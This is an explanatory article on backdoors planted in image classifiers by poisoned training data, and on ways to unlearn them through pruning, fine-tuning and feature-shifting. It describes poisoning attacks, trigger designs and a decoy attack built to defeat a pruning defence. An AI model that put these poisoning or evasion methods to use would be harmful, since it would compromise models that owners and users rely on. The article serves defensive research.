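# Choosing what to keep when unlearning a backdoor from a neural network

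## Backdoors, unlearning and the choice of what to keep

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained neural network that produces an answer chosen by an attacker (the target class) whenever a certain pattern (the trigger) appears in the input. On inputs without the trigger, the network performs about as well as a normally trained one. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built an early example, a classifier for American traffic signs. It scored 89.3% on ordinary signs, compared with 90.0% for a normally trained network, but it classified stop signs bearing a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as speed limit signs nine times out of ten.

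Many owners who suspect a backdoor cannot train a replacement network, because they downloaded the original or paid someone else to train it, and they lack the data or computing power to do it themselves. Adapting the network to a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, so part of the backdoor had survived.

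Unlearning changes a trained network so that it loses a chosen behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. Unlearning a backdoor must remove the attacker's rule and preserve everything else the network learned. Nothing in the weights marks which parts encode the rule, so the defender has to choose what to preserve, and researchers disagree about how to choose.

### How poisoned data create a backdoor

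A network learns to classify by adjusting its weights, the numbers that govern its computation, until its answers on a set of labelled examples match the labels. An attacker who can alter some of those examples can teach the network an extra rule. In the basic attack, the attacker picks a small share of the training images, pastes the trigger onto each, relabels them as the target class and puts them into the training set. The victim then trains the network as usual.

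Suppose fifty photographs of dogs carry a small red square and the label "cat". Their fur, ears and muzzles indicate "dog", just as in the thousands of dog photographs with correct labels, so only the square separates the two groups. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, give this as the reason why wrong labels make a trigger easy to learn. Training therefore teaches the network to associate the square strongly with "cat". Clean photographs never contain the square, so this association causes no errors on them that training would correct.

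Gu and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits but give an attacker's chosen answer when a single bright pixel appeared in the bottom right corner. They tested 90 versions of the attack, one for each pair of a true digit and a target digit. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some versions fell slightly. The network failed to give the attacker's answer on at most 0.09% of triggered images. An owner who tests such a network on clean images, as owners normally do, will see nothing wrong.

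The attacker does not need to control much of the training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues added about 50 altered pictures to a face-recognition training set of around 600,000. They used a pair of glasses as the trigger, and the trained model identified more than 90% of the faces wearing them as the target person.

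Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that a backdoored network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from outside the target class that the network assigns to that class. Inputs from the target class are excluded because the attacker's answer is correct for them. An attacker wants both numbers high. A defender wants the purified model, the network after the defence, to keep its clean accuracy and have an attack success rate of roughly zero. These two measures can still mislead, because a network that no longer recognises the target class at all also has a low attack success rate. *InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) therefore reports accuracy on the target class separately.

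### The standard attacks

Researchers test defences against a fairly stable set of attacks, which differ in what the trigger looks like and whether the attacker changes labels. In a clean-label attack, the altered training pictures keep their correct labels, so someone looking through the data won't find a dog labelled "cat".

- BadNets pastes a small fixed patch onto the image and changes the label.
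- Blended, from Chen and colleagues, lays a faint second image over the whole picture: each pixel becomes α times the pattern plus (1 − α) times the original, with a wrong label.
- WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, introduced, bends the image slightly and smoothly, so that the trigger adds no new content; the attacker also controls the training process.
- SIG, the attack of Barni and colleagues, adds a weak sinusoidal pattern of stripes to pictures of the target class and leaves their labels alone.
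- Refool, from Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, adds a reflection of another photograph, as if the camera had looked through a window pane, again only to target-class pictures with correct labels.
- Narcissus, the clean-label attack of Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, computes a pattern that pushes images further towards the inside of the target class.

Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out because the network may never learn the trigger. If a cat picture with stripes keeps the label "cat", the network can already get it right from the ears and the fur, without using the stripes. Barni and colleagues found in 2019 that their attack on handwritten digits weakened quickly once they altered less than a fifth of the target class. Attacks with wrong labels needed only a few per cent. There is also an upper limit on how many pictures to alter, because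 the attacker wants the stripes to be sufficient for the answer "cat" but not necessary. If nearly every cat carried the stripes, the network would rely on them so heavily that it would fail on cats without them.

Zeng and colleagues' Narcissus attack avoids the difficulty by matching the trigger to the target class. Earlier attackers had picked an arbitrary pattern and relied on many examples to tie it to the label. Narcissus uses a helper network to find a pattern that the network already associates with the target class, so the trigger is close to features that are useful for recognising that class. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, altering 0.05% of the training data sent 85.81% of triggered test images to the target class. Earlier clean-label attacks reached 1.72% with the same amount of poison.

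The older attacks still work on newer networks. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a large model that links images and text, after poisoning 3% of the fine-tuning data with patches, overlays and warps. The attacks succeeded 91.4% to almost 100% of the time across three datasets.

### What the defender has to work with

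The defender usually arrives after all this has happened. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender who has downloaded a trained model from a public platform and wants to clean it before use. They have some clean data, but too little to train a replacement. They do not have the poisoned training set and may not know the target class.

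*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, typically uses a clean set of 5% of the training data. For CIFAR-10, a common benchmark with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, that is 2,500 pictures, or 250 per class. A defender who doesn't know the target class can try each of the ten in turn, but doing the same with a thousand classes takes much more computation.

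Abdelraheem and colleagues distinguish a trigger-known setting, in which someone has identified the attack and can supply examples of it, from a trigger-unknown setting, in which the defender has only clean data. In their trigger-known experiments on image classifiers, the defender had 2,000 triggered pictures. Most of the difficulty of choosing what to keep comes from not having such examples.

### The objective and its two missing halves

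Unlearning has a standard mathematical form, which *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) sets out and *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) restates in nearly the same terms:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big]\; +\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and both terms are losses, numbers that grow as the network's answers move away from the desired ones. The first term, the forget loss, is an average over a forget set $D_f$ of examples on which the network's behaviour should change. The second, the keep loss, is an average over a retain set $D_r$ of examples on which its behaviour should stay the same. The factor λ sets how much the keep loss counts relative to the forget loss, and at λ = 0 the defender considers only the forget loss.

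For a backdoor, the ideal contents of the two sets are easy to specify. The forget set should contain triggered inputs, each with its true label as the target. The retain set should cover every kind of clean input the network will meet. A defender who had both sets could minimise the sum of the losses on them, and the result would determine which features survive.

The trouble is that the defender has no triggered inputs for the first term. One substitute is adversarial unlearning: find changes to clean inputs that make the network go wrong, then train it to classify the changed inputs correctly. Zhu and colleagues write the forget loss in this way, as

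$$\max_{\delta\in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell_{adv}(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y)\big]$$

where $f$ is the network, δ is the change to the input and $S$ is the set of changes the defender is willing to consider. This gives the first term something to work on, but the choice of $S$ is a guess about what triggers look like. The history of WaNet shows how such a guess can fail. Nguyen and Tran observed in 2021 that earlier defences all took triggers to be patches, and designed a warp to break that assumption.

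There is data for the second term, but only a small sample. Two hundred and fifty pictures of cats will show how cats commonly look but miss many of the rarer variations. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) notes that many of the features that help a network on new data occur in only a few training examples. A low keep loss on the sample is therefore weak evidence that the network has kept those features.

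The defender also cannot check the result against the ideal. Zhu and colleagues define complete backdoor unlearning as the point at which the purified model gives the same outputs as a never-poisoned model on both clean and triggered inputs, but the defender has no never-poisoned model to compare with. Adjusting λ does not solve these problems, since it changes the penalty for forgetting without supplying the missing examples. Every defence therefore adds an assumption about which features belong to the backdoor and which to the task.

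### A constructed example

A feature here is a property of the input that the network computes and uses. The network may represent it in one neuron, a group of neurons, or a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons' activity). Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature more abstractly, as any yes-or-no function of the input, such as whether a picture contains cat ears or the red square. Task features are the ones the network needs for correct answers on clean inputs, and trigger features are the ones through which the trigger changes the answer. Unlearning becomes hard when the same feature is both.

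A constructed example with three features makes the difference plain. Let a classifier compute the score

$$2a + 4b + 4c - 3$$

and answer "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. Each of a, b and c is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Ordinary cats have a and b. Some unusual cats have only b, and dogs have neither. No clean picture contains c. The table gives the scores before and after three possible repairs, for two different triggers.

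| Input | a, b, c | Original score | c deleted | b deleted | b's weight halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Cat with only b | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Dog | 0, 0, 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Dog, trigger sets c | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog, trigger sets b | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

Suppose first that a trigger sets c to 1. A picture of a dog with this trigger scores 1, so the classifier labels it "cat". Deleting c brings the score back to −3 and changes nothing for clean pictures.

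Even here, the clean data give the defender no reason to delete c. The feature is 0 in every clean picture, so changing its weight doesn't change the keep loss. Further training on clean pictures alone would therefore leave the weight as it is, unless the training method shrinks all weights. To delete c, the defender has to add a principle, such as that a feature absent from the clean data can be removed. That principle is right in this case, but it would be wrong if c were a real sign of a rare breed missing from the defender's sample.

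If the trigger sets b to 1 instead, the triggered dog again scores 1. Deleting b corrects the dog's classification, but every cat then scores below zero, so the classifier can no longer answer "cat". Halving b's weight lowers the triggered dog's score to −1 and keeps ordinary cats positive at 1, but cats that have only b score −1 and are misclassified as dogs.

No choice of weights can close the backdoor and still get the unusual cats right. A cat with only b and a dog with the trigger have identical features, so any rule that uses only a, b and c must give both the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them. The defender can classify the unusual cats correctly and leave the backdoor open by making the factor λ large, or close the backdoor and misclassify those cats by making it small.

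The defender may not notice the loss, either. If one cat in 500 has only b, a random sample of 250 cats contains none of them about 61% of the time. In that case, the repaired network would have perfect clean accuracy on the sample.

A real network computes thousands of features, and some other feature might separate the unusual cat from the triggered dog. The defender could then move weight onto that feature and keep both answers right. How much accuracy unlearning sacrifices in practice therefore depends on whether real triggers act more like c or more like b, and there are cases near both ends. In their digit network, Gu and colleagues found filters, small pattern detectors in the first layer, that responded specifically to the trigger. In one of their traffic-sign networks, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. Both findings look like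 c. Narcissus is a deliberate attempt to build a trigger like b, and Zeng and colleagues argued in 2022 that any attempt to remove it would damage accuracy first. This sharing of neurons or directions between trigger and task features is called entanglement, and it means that removing one harms the other.

Researchers have taken four positions on how to choose what to keep. Some keep the features that clean inputs use and treat the rest as expendable. Others try to find the trigger and keep whatever it doesn't affect. They often use trigger inversion, optimising inputs against the network until some pattern acts like the trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues treat the clean task and the backdoor as two separate directions in the network's weight space, and subtract the backdoor direction. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nothing separates a trigger from an ordinary feature until the defender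 assumes something about the data or the attack.

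## Keeping what clean data use

A defender who keeps the features that clean inputs use, and treats everything else as expendable, doesn't need to find the trigger. This matters because a defence built around one kind of trigger may miss other kinds, as WaNet showed. The clean task stays the same whatever the attacker did, and the defender has examples of it.

The attacker's need to keep clean accuracy high also favours this approach. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) inferred that a backdoored network has spare capacity, since it learned to misbehave on triggered inputs without losing accuracy on clean ones. Engineers shrinking networks to save computing power had already found that they could delete many neurons with little loss of accuracy. If the backdoor uses that spare capacity, the defender can remove it by deleting the spare neurons.

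Mistakes are also easier to notice with this approach, because deleting a common task feature lowers clean accuracy. Further training on clean data can restore some of that accuracy. If a defender instead reconstructs the wrong trigger, clean accuracy looks normal while the real trigger still works.

The argument has a gap, though, because fine-tuning (a little further training on clean data) can leave a backdoor in place. As with feature c in the cat classifier, training on clean data doesn't push the network to remove a feature those data never use. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed a backdoor from a face-recognition network. But after fine-tuning, a backdoor in a speech network still worked 44% of the time, down from 77%, and one in a traffic-sign network still worked 92% of the time, down from 99%.

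Methods in this family therefore also use a signature, a measurable property that is supposed to mark the parts of the network that carry the backdoor. Much of the difference between these methods is in which signature they use.

### Pruning suspect neurons

Fine-Pruning selects neurons to delete by their low activity on clean inputs. The defender runs these inputs through the network and records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that scan the image for patterns. They then delete neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stop once accuracy on a held-out clean validation set has fallen by a chosen amount.

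Liu and colleagues saw roughly three phases. The earliest deletions removed neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activated, so nothing changed. The next deletions removed neurons that only triggered inputs activated, and the attack success rate collapsed, but only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone. Further deletions began to remove neurons that clean inputs used, and accuracy fell. A defender without triggered inputs can't measure the attack success rate, so they have to use the drop in clean accuracy to decide when to stop. With a permitted drop of about 4%, pruning cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

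They then attacked their own defence. The attacker trains a clean network, deletes the neurons that are quiet on clean inputs, and trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so the backdoor has to share neurons with the task. The attacker then puts the deleted neurons back as decoys, with settings that keep them silent on clean inputs. A defender who prunes the quietest neurons first deletes the decoys and leaves the backdoor intact. On the face network, clean accuracy had dropped below 23% by the time pruning disabled the backdoor.

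The remedy was to fine-tune on clean inputs after pruning. Pruning deletes the backdoor if the attacker has put it in neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs. If the attacker has used neurons that clean inputs activate, fine-tuning changes those neurons' weights. The combination cut the speech backdoor's success rate to 2% for the ordinary attack and 0% for the pruning-aware one, and no network lost more than 0.2 percentage points of clean accuracy. The traffic-sign backdoor still succeeded 29% and 37% of the time, respectively. It was harder to defend against because any wrong answer counted as a success.

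Those results date from 2018, and pruning the neurons that are least active on clean data did badly in later tests. *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) tested Fine-Pruning with 500 clean images against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate fell only from 96.3% to 56.5%, while clean accuracy dropped from 93.5% to 85.8%.

#### Sensitivity to small weight changes

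In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) judged neurons by their sensitivity to small changes instead of by how quiet they were. They multiplied each neuron's weights by a number close to 1, and its bias (a constant added to the sum of its weighted inputs) by another, and searched for the combination that caused the most errors on clean images. Changes of the same size caused more errors in backdoored networks than in a normal one. The backdoored networks assigned most of the clean images they misclassified to the target class, although none contained the trigger.

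For example, a neuron's weighted inputs might add up to 2.0 on a clean image, with a bias of −2.2. The total is then −0.2, so the neuron is inactive, as most neurons in image classifiers are when the total is negative. If the weights grow by 40% and the bias shrinks by 40%, the total becomes 2.8 − 1.32 = 1.48 and the neuron becomes active. If it belongs to the backdoor, it then pushes the answer towards the target class. So small weight changes can have the same effect as the trigger, and the defender can find them using clean images alone.

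Adversarial Neuron Pruning turns this into a way of choosing what to delete. Each neuron gets a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and the defender solves

$$\min_{m}\; \alpha\, L(m\odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta|,|\xi|\le\epsilon} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

where $L$ is the error on clean data, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, ⊙ applies each neuron's multiplier to that neuron, and δ and ξ are the harmful changes, limited in size by ε. The first term rewards clean accuracy. The second rewards a network that small changes cannot easily break, which the optimiser can achieve by turning down the neurons responsible. Afterwards the defender deletes every neuron whose mask has fallen below a threshold.

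With 500 clean images, this method cut the success rate of five of six attacks on CIFAR-10 to below 1% and that of the sixth to about 4%. Average clean accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points. 500 images can be enough because the method sets one mask per neuron, about 4,800 in this network, rather than adjusting 11 million weights.

When Wu and Wang dropped the sensitivity term and optimised the masks for clean accuracy alone, no mask came close to zero and the attack kept working. Deleting the lowest-ranked neurons eventually removed the backdoor, but only once accuracy had begun to fall. The clean images helped to preserve accuracy on the task, but the sensitivity test was mainly responsible for identifying the backdoor.

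Sensitivity is also an imperfect sign of a backdoor neuron. Normal networks have sensitive neurons too, and Wu and Wang suspected that their method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, sometimes deleted neurons unrelated to the backdoor. When they searched for harmful changes within their standard size limit, going from one search step to ten raised the attack success rate after pruning from 0.5% to 31%, because too many neurons looked suspicious. In Li and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate after Adversarial Neuron Pruning averaged 14.3%, but it was 74.8% for an attack that optimises the poisoned images so that their internal features resemble those of clean images.

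#### Sensitivity to the input

Both methods need some clean data. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tries to find the backdoor using only the network's weights. Its method, CLP, starts from the fact that a small trigger can completely change a network's answer, so some part of the network must respond very strongly to a small change in the image.

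The Lipschitz constant of a function measures this. It is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|g(x)-g(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. In other words, the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a map of responses called a channel, and the channel Lipschitz constant applies the definition to the function that takes the image to that one channel. Computing it exactly is hard, but the weights give an upper bound:

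$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\mathrm{Lip}} \le \|w_k^{(l)}\|\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $F_k^{(l)}$ is channel $k$ of layer $l$, $w_k^{(l)}$ contains that channel's weights, and σ(W) is the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix W can stretch a vector. The product over earlier layers is the same for every channel in a layer, so the defender can drop it and compare the channels' own weights. CLP deletes each channel whose value exceeds the layer's average by more than $u$ standard deviations, with $u$ = 3 on CIFAR-10.

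To check the idea, Zheng and colleagues trained a network with a BadNets backdoor and measured how much each channel changed when they added the trigger. The channels that changed most usually had high bounds. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CLP reduced the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points, in under three seconds on an ordinary processor. On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack success rate fell to 1.9% and clean accuracy dropped by 1.0 point.

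Without data, the defender can't check whether $u$ is right. Values between 3 and 4 worked on most networks Zheng and colleagues tried, but the best value for one common design was about 9, which failed on the others. A high constant also shows only that a channel could respond strongly to some change in the image, so a channel for a task feature that depends on fine detail could have one too. The hardest case was a clean-label attack, where accuracy began to fall soon after the backdoor disappeared. Its backdoor channels seemed to stand out less, and with 1% of the data poisoned, the attack still succeeded about 10% of the time.

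#### Breaking the task to expose the backdoor

In Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, Li and colleagues damaged the network's ability to do the clean task and looked at what remained, instead of looking for the backdoor in the intact network. The procedure has three steps.

1. Train the network to make its error on clean images as large as possible, changing every weight freely, until its accuracy is no better than guessing.
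2. Freeze the damaged weights, give each filter a single multiplier between 0 and 1, and adjust only the multipliers to bring the error on the same images back down.
3. Return to the original network and delete the filters whose multipliers fell close to zero.

The first step mostly damages the features that clean images use. The backdoor survives because clean images barely activate it, and the damaged network tends to predict the target class whatever the input.

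The second step has to be coarser than the first. If the recovery could change every weight freely, it would mostly return the clean features to their old values and leave the backdoor as it was, and the defender would have learned nothing. With one multiplier per filter, it cannot repair the clean features individually. Li and colleagues argue that it must then reuse the dormant backdoor neurons to compensate, and that the multipliers of the filters containing them fall towards zero in the process. A simpler explanation may be that a multiplier capped at 1 can only weaken a filter. When a network wrongly gives the target class for almost every input, the most useful filters to weaken are the ones that push the answer towards that class.

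Their experiments suggest that both steps are needed, whichever explanation is right. Against BadNets, recovery without the earlier damage left the attack success rate at 100%. Pruning straight after the damage brought it to 0% but cut clean accuracy to 40.5%. The full procedure gave an attack success rate of 0.2% and clean accuracy of 92.2%. The backdoor features hardly changed when unlearning and recovery both worked on individual weights, or when both worked on whole filters.

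Using 500 clean images, the method reduced the average success rate of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.3% to 5.0%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points. It deleted 41 neurons to remove the BadNets backdoor, compared with 94 for Adversarial Neuron Pruning.

### Disturbing the network and rebuilding it

A defender who doubts that any signature picks out the right neurons can instead disturb much of the network, then retrain it on clean data to restore its performance on the task. The defender hopes the backdoor won't come back, because nothing in the clean data teaches it.

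Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, did this in two rounds of training. In the first, they gave clean images random wrong labels and trained the network on them until it lost most of its accuracy. In the second, they trained it on correctly labelled clean images until it regained 97% of its original accuracy. The method's name refers to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill abruptly when it learns a new one.

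The wrong labels are there to make the network change. A backdoored network already classifies clean images correctly, so fine-tuning on correct labels finds little error to reduce and hardly moves the weights. To make this precise, Zhu and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a trained network as a weighted sum of fixed features. In that approximation, the amount of forgetting depends on the residual

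$$\tilde{y} = y - f(x)$$

which is the gap between the new labels and the network's present answers. Correct labels make the residual close to zero. Wrong labels make it as large as possible for a given set of images, and this maximises forgetting on other inputs too, including triggered ones that the defender has never seen.

A second result is that rebuilding the network by training on clean images changes its outputs most on inputs whose internal features resemble those of the training images. Other clean inputs have similar features, so the network relearns the task. Triggered inputs should have less similar features, so the backdoor should stay forgotten. This depends on trigger features differing from task features, and a defender may not know whether they do. The theory therefore explains why the method works on a backdoor with separate features, but does not show that it works on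 one that shares the task's features.

On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues used 0.1% of the training data (50 images) for forgetting and 10% (5,000 images) for relearning. Across two attacks and four network designs, this reduced the attack success rate to between 1.2% and 3.7%, and clean accuracy fell by less than a point on average. The method lowered accuracy by only about one point in networks without a backdoor, so an owner could use it on a network they suspect has one.

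#### Why ordinary fine-tuning fails at low poisoning rates

Several earlier researchers had reported good results from fine-tuning, and Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) explained why those results were misleading in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. They varied the share of training examples that the attacker alters (the poisoning rate) from 20% down to 0.5%. They then tried two repairs that need little computation: fine-tuning the whole network, and retraining only its last layer, which uses the features to choose a class.

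When at least 10% of the data was poisoned, last-layer retraining and full fine-tuning both worked against BadNets, Blended and a third attack with wrong labels. Retraining only the last layer brought the attack success rate below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Both repairs failed at lower poisoning rates. With 1% of the data poisoned, the BadNets backdoor still worked 100% of the time after last-layer retraining and 99.8% after full fine-tuning. For Blended, the figures were 99.0% and 82.4%.

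Min and colleagues made a two-dimensional plot of the features that reach the last layer. In a network trained with 10% poison, the triggered images formed their own cluster, so a new last layer could classify that cluster differently. At 1%, they were mixed in with genuine images of the target class. A plausible reason is that 10% of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 poisoned images, as many as the class has genuine ones, which is enough for the network to learn separate features for the trigger. With 500 poisoned images, the network may instead represent them using the features it has already learned for the class.

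Plots of this kind can distort distances, so an intervention gives more convincing evidence. Min and colleagues replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it, and retrained everything below it on clean data, which forced the features to change to fit the new layer. Averaged over four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, the attack success rate fell to 15.1%, compared with 90.9% after retraining only the last layer. Clean accuracy was 91.8%, about three points lower than before any repair.

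Feature Shift Tuning is their attempt to force the same change at less cost. It starts with a random last layer and trains the whole network to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] + \alpha\,\langle w,\, w^{\mathrm{ori}}\rangle \qquad \text{with } \|w\| = \|w^{\mathrm{ori}}\|$$

where $w$ stands for the new last-layer weights, $w^{\mathrm{ori}}$ for the old ones and α for the strength of the penalty. The inner product ⟨w, w^ori⟩ is large when the two sets of weights point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. The condition on length stops the optimiser from lowering the penalty simply by making the weights huge. The network therefore has to read its features in a new way, and the features shift to keep clean images correctly classified. Ideally the defender would push triggered and clean features apart directly, but that would take triggered images. The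 old last layer serves as a stand-in.

When the defender had 2% of the CIFAR-10 training data (1,000 images) and poisoning rates ranged from 0.3% to 5%, the average attack success rate fell from 87.8% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell by one percentage point. One of the attacks, Adaptive-Blend, adds specially labelled images to make triggered and clean features hard to tell apart. Its success rate fell from 83.0% to 1.4%. Clean accuracy fell further on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With 5% of the data, the defender reduced the attack success rate to 0.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.2% to 79.7%.

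#### Combining the two approaches

Changing the whole last layer may disturb more than necessary. Min, Pham and Sun (2024) proposed ULRL ("unlearn and relearn") in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*. This method looks for suspicious neurons and retunes only those. The defender raises the network's error on a small clean set until it is close to guessing, and records how much the weights of each last-layer neuron changed. Neurons with unusually large changes count as suspicious. The defender then restores the original network, gives the suspicious neurons random weights and trains them on clean data, with a penalty that pushes their new weights to point away from the old ones. In tests on 12 types of backdoor, ULRL did better than five other defences.

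ULRL and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning both begin by raising the network's error on clean images, but they appear to interpret the resulting changes in opposite ways. Li and colleagues hold that this step mainly changes clean neurons and leaves backdoor neurons alone, while ULRL treats the largest changes as the sign of a backdoor. The two views may still be compatible, because ULRL examines only the last layer, where each neuron corresponds to one class and a suspicious neuron therefore indicates a suspicious class. If raising the error pushes clean images towards the target class, as Li and colleagues observed, the weights of that class's neuron could well change a lot even while backdoor neurons in earlier layers stay the same.

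The table gives average results on CIFAR-10 for the methods with comparable figures. Testers used different sets of attacks, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Tested by | Clean images | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Li and colleagues | 500 | 96.3% → 56.5% | 93.5% → 85.8% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Wu and Wang | 500 | 97.6% → 1.2% | 94.0% → 92.5% |
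| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Li and colleagues | 500 | 96.3% → 14.3% | 93.5% → 90.6% |
| CLP | Zheng and colleagues | none | 98.7% → 2.8% | 94.0% → 93.4% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | Li and colleagues | 500 | 96.3% → 5.0% | 93.5% → 92.2% |
| Selective Amnesia | Zhu and colleagues | 50 to forget, 5,000 to relearn | 100% → 2.3% | 93.7% → 92.8% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | Min and colleagues | 1,000 | 87.8% → 0.5% | 94.1% → 93.1% |

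Except for the two retests, each row reports results from the researchers who designed the method. Adversarial Neuron Pruning did noticeably worse when other researchers tested it, and the other methods might too. The figures date from 2021 to 2023, and a comparison of such methods across eight attacks followed in 2026.

### Useful features that the clean data miss

Using clean data to choose what to keep works only as well as the quality of that data allows. A set of 500 CIFAR-10 images contains only about 50 cats. If one cat in 500 is unusual, as in the earlier example, the chance that the set includes no unusual cats is about 90%, up from 61%.

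The risk of losing rare features depends on how much of the network a method changes. Fine-Pruning deletes most of a layer before it reaches the backdoor, so it is likely to delete rare features too. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning removed fewer than 1% of the neurons against BadNets and about 3% against its hardest case, so a rare feature stored in other neurons would survive even if no clean image activated it. The best defense of pruning is probably that the clean data don't have to activate every feature the network keeps, as long as the backdoor signature is precise enough to leave most features alone.

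The methods that rebuild change far more weights, so that defense doesn't quite apply to them, but much of what the network learned still survives. Zhu and colleagues found that the forgetting round changed the layers near the output a lot and those near the input much less, so the general features in the early layers were still available for relearning. They also trained a fresh network on the same 10% of CIFAR-10 that they used for relearning. It reached 71.8% accuracy, while the treated network reached 91.4%, close to the 92.2% of a network trained on the full dataset. The treated network had therefore kept a great deal that it could not have learned from the small sample.

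Neither reply resolves the question for the rarest features, because losing them would hardly change average accuracy. Feature Shift Tuning also lost 5.5 points on Tiny-ImageNet, where five per cent of the training set is only about 25 images per class. This suggests that the problem grows with the number of classes.

More clean data generally helped Selective Amnesia but sometimes hurt Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. When Li and colleagues raised the clean set from 1% to 10% of the training data, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% for two attacks whose patterns cover the whole image. They suspect that having more images to unlearn from made the method more likely to prune clean neurons by accident. A larger sample gives better information about the task, but it can also disrupt a signature that the researchers tuned on a small one.

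### Trigger features that clean inputs also use

The opposite error is to keep a feature because clean inputs use it, even though the trigger also uses it. In 2018, Liu and colleagues created such a case deliberately by forcing the task and the backdoor into the same neurons. The work on poisoning rates shows that an attacker can get a similar result without intending to, just by poisoning less data.

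This is a particular problem for pruning, which must either keep or delete a shared neuron. Li and colleagues tested BadNets on CIFAR-10 with fewer and fewer poisoned images. At a 10% poisoning rate, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning left clean accuracy at 92.2%. At 1%, it left 84.8%. With only 250 poisoned images, it removed the backdoor completely, but clean accuracy fell to 56.3%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 77.3%. At the 1% rate, Adversarial Neuron Pruning left clean accuracy at only 59.4%, and the backdoor still worked three times out of four.

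That last result needs some caution, because Min and colleagues also ran Adversarial Neuron Pruning against BadNets at 1% poison and got an attack success rate of 0.8% with clean accuracy of 92.4%. They had 1,000 clean images rather than 500 and may have tuned the method differently. Results this far apart on nominally the same attack suggest that a defender who cannot measure the attack success rate should not count on getting the better result. They also weaken any claim that low poisoning rates defeat pruning in general.

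The usual reply is that a backdoor can still be unlearned when it shares a feature with clean data. Fine-tuning after pruning can reweight a shared neuron without deleting it, and Feature Shift Tuning goes further by making the network represent clean images in a new way. Both methods depend on the network having another feature that can replace the shared one, as the earlier cat classifier would need for b. The results against Adaptive-Blend suggest that networks trained on CIFAR-10 often have such a feature, at least for the common images that make up most of the test set.

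Zhu and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how much accuracy this can lose. Some owners plant a backdoor in their own network as a watermark, to prove ownership if someone steals it, and one design deliberately entangles the watermark with the task so that removing it ruins the network. When they applied Selective Amnesia to such a network on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the benchmark, accuracy stayed below 54% if the defender relearned from 5% of the training data or less. With 8% or more, accuracy returned to the original 60%. The defender could therefore replace the features that the watermark shared with the task, but doing so took more clean data than defenders often have.

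Selective Amnesia worked less well when the trigger exploited something the network had learned from clean data. Zhu and colleagues used trigger inversion on networks that nobody had attacked and found patterns that sent 72% to 85% of the tested images to a chosen class. After the networks went through forgetting and then relearned from 1% of the training data, these natural backdoors still worked 43% to 60% of the time. Relearning from images outside the training set lowered this to about 29% to 34%. Clean data probably teach the feature behind such a pattern, so relearning from clean data brings it back.

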